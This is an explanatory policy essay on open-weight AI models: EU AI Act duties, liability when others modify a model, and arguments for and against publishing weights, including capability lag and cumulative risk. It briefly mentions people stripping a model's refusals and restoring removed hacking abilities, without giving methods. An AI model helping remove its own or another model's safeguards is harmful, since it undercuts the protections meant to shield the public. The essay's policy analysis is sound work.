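The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

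These developers have to evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues take this list from the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

Some of these duties fit open-weight models badly. A developer can evaluate an open model as thoroughly as a hosted one, provided the evaluation covers tampering. But it can report only the incidents it hears about, and protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until it publishes them. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of a hosted model can do this quickly, but the developer of an open model can withdraw only its own copy.

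Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that makes an open model more dangerous could therefore become responsible for evaluating the result. The rule is unlikely to affect someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads it anonymously. Tse and colleagues say nobody has yet settled who is responsible when people modify an open model for harmful purposes.

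### The dispute over open weights

Besides the gains for privacy and research, supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can check a developer's claims and that people get defences that don't depend on one company. If the only capable models are hosted, a provider's technical failure, price rise or mistaken ban can leave a hospital or a country without a tool it relies on. Tse and colleagues make this case, and DeepSeek's policy lists the same benefits in almost the same words, so the two documents aren't independent support for it.

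The argument for withholding weights is that an open release gives up the safeguards that only a hosted provider can enforce. Transformer argues that models may soon be dangerous enough for this loss to matter a great deal, so developers need to find out how dangerous a model is before they publish its weights. It also warns that a careless release gives competitors an excuse to be careless too. However, it says that DeepSeek's V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and it identifies few cases in which the company's models had caused serious harm.

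Supporters of openness can point out that withholding one model may achieve little if a similar one will soon be available anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GLM-5.2 suggested a four-month lag for hacking. If that lag holds, a developer that refuses to publish a model delays attackers by a few months at most. But those tests covered narrow tasks, and a model that solves isolated problems may still fail at a complete attack, which takes many steps in a row. The lag for real attacks could therefore be quite different.

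The argument also assumes that some other developer will publish. Suppose five companies could each release a similar model. If four will release theirs, the fifth achieves almost nothing by holding back, and each company can reason this way about the others. But if all five agreed to wait, the ability would stay behind hosted safeguards until a sixth company caught up. A company that considers only its own marginal risk can therefore make a defensible decision that contributes to a bad outcome, and only a shared rule can change that.

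Supporters of openness have a stronger case on concentration of power. A company that gives a powerful model only to vetted partners decides who benefits from it. Releasing the weights takes that decision away from the company and gives smaller firms something to build on. But users still depend on a few companies to train and publish the next model. If DeepSeek began to withhold its best weights, its users could be left with an ageing model. Vetting could also be made fairer without opening the model to everyone, for instance by having an independent body decide who qualifies.

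Open models help defenders most clearly when a hosted service won't, as Hugging Face found when it was under attack. Alibaba and Tencent have tried a compromise by releasing advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, according to Actualno. The reduction could also make the models less useful to defenders, who often need to know how an attack works, and it protects the public only if the abilities are hard to restore.

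Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the subject. A defender who finds a software flaw first can fix it for everyone, but a vaccine takes time to develop even when a biological threat is discovered early. Tse and colleagues accept that open weights lower the overall risk only if defences improve faster than models do and faster than attackers obtain the models. The case for publishing is therefore weaker for a model with unusual biological abilities than for one that is equally advanced at finding software flaws.

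A series of cautious releases can add up to a large risk. Suppose the strongest open model scores 45 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts set the red line at 60. Five developers then each publish a model that scores three points more than the one before. Each can truthfully say that its release adds only three points, yet the fifth model reaches the red line. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of past releases, and DeepSeek says it will record each model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. To make that record useful, a developer would have to count other companies' releases too, and compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest model available.
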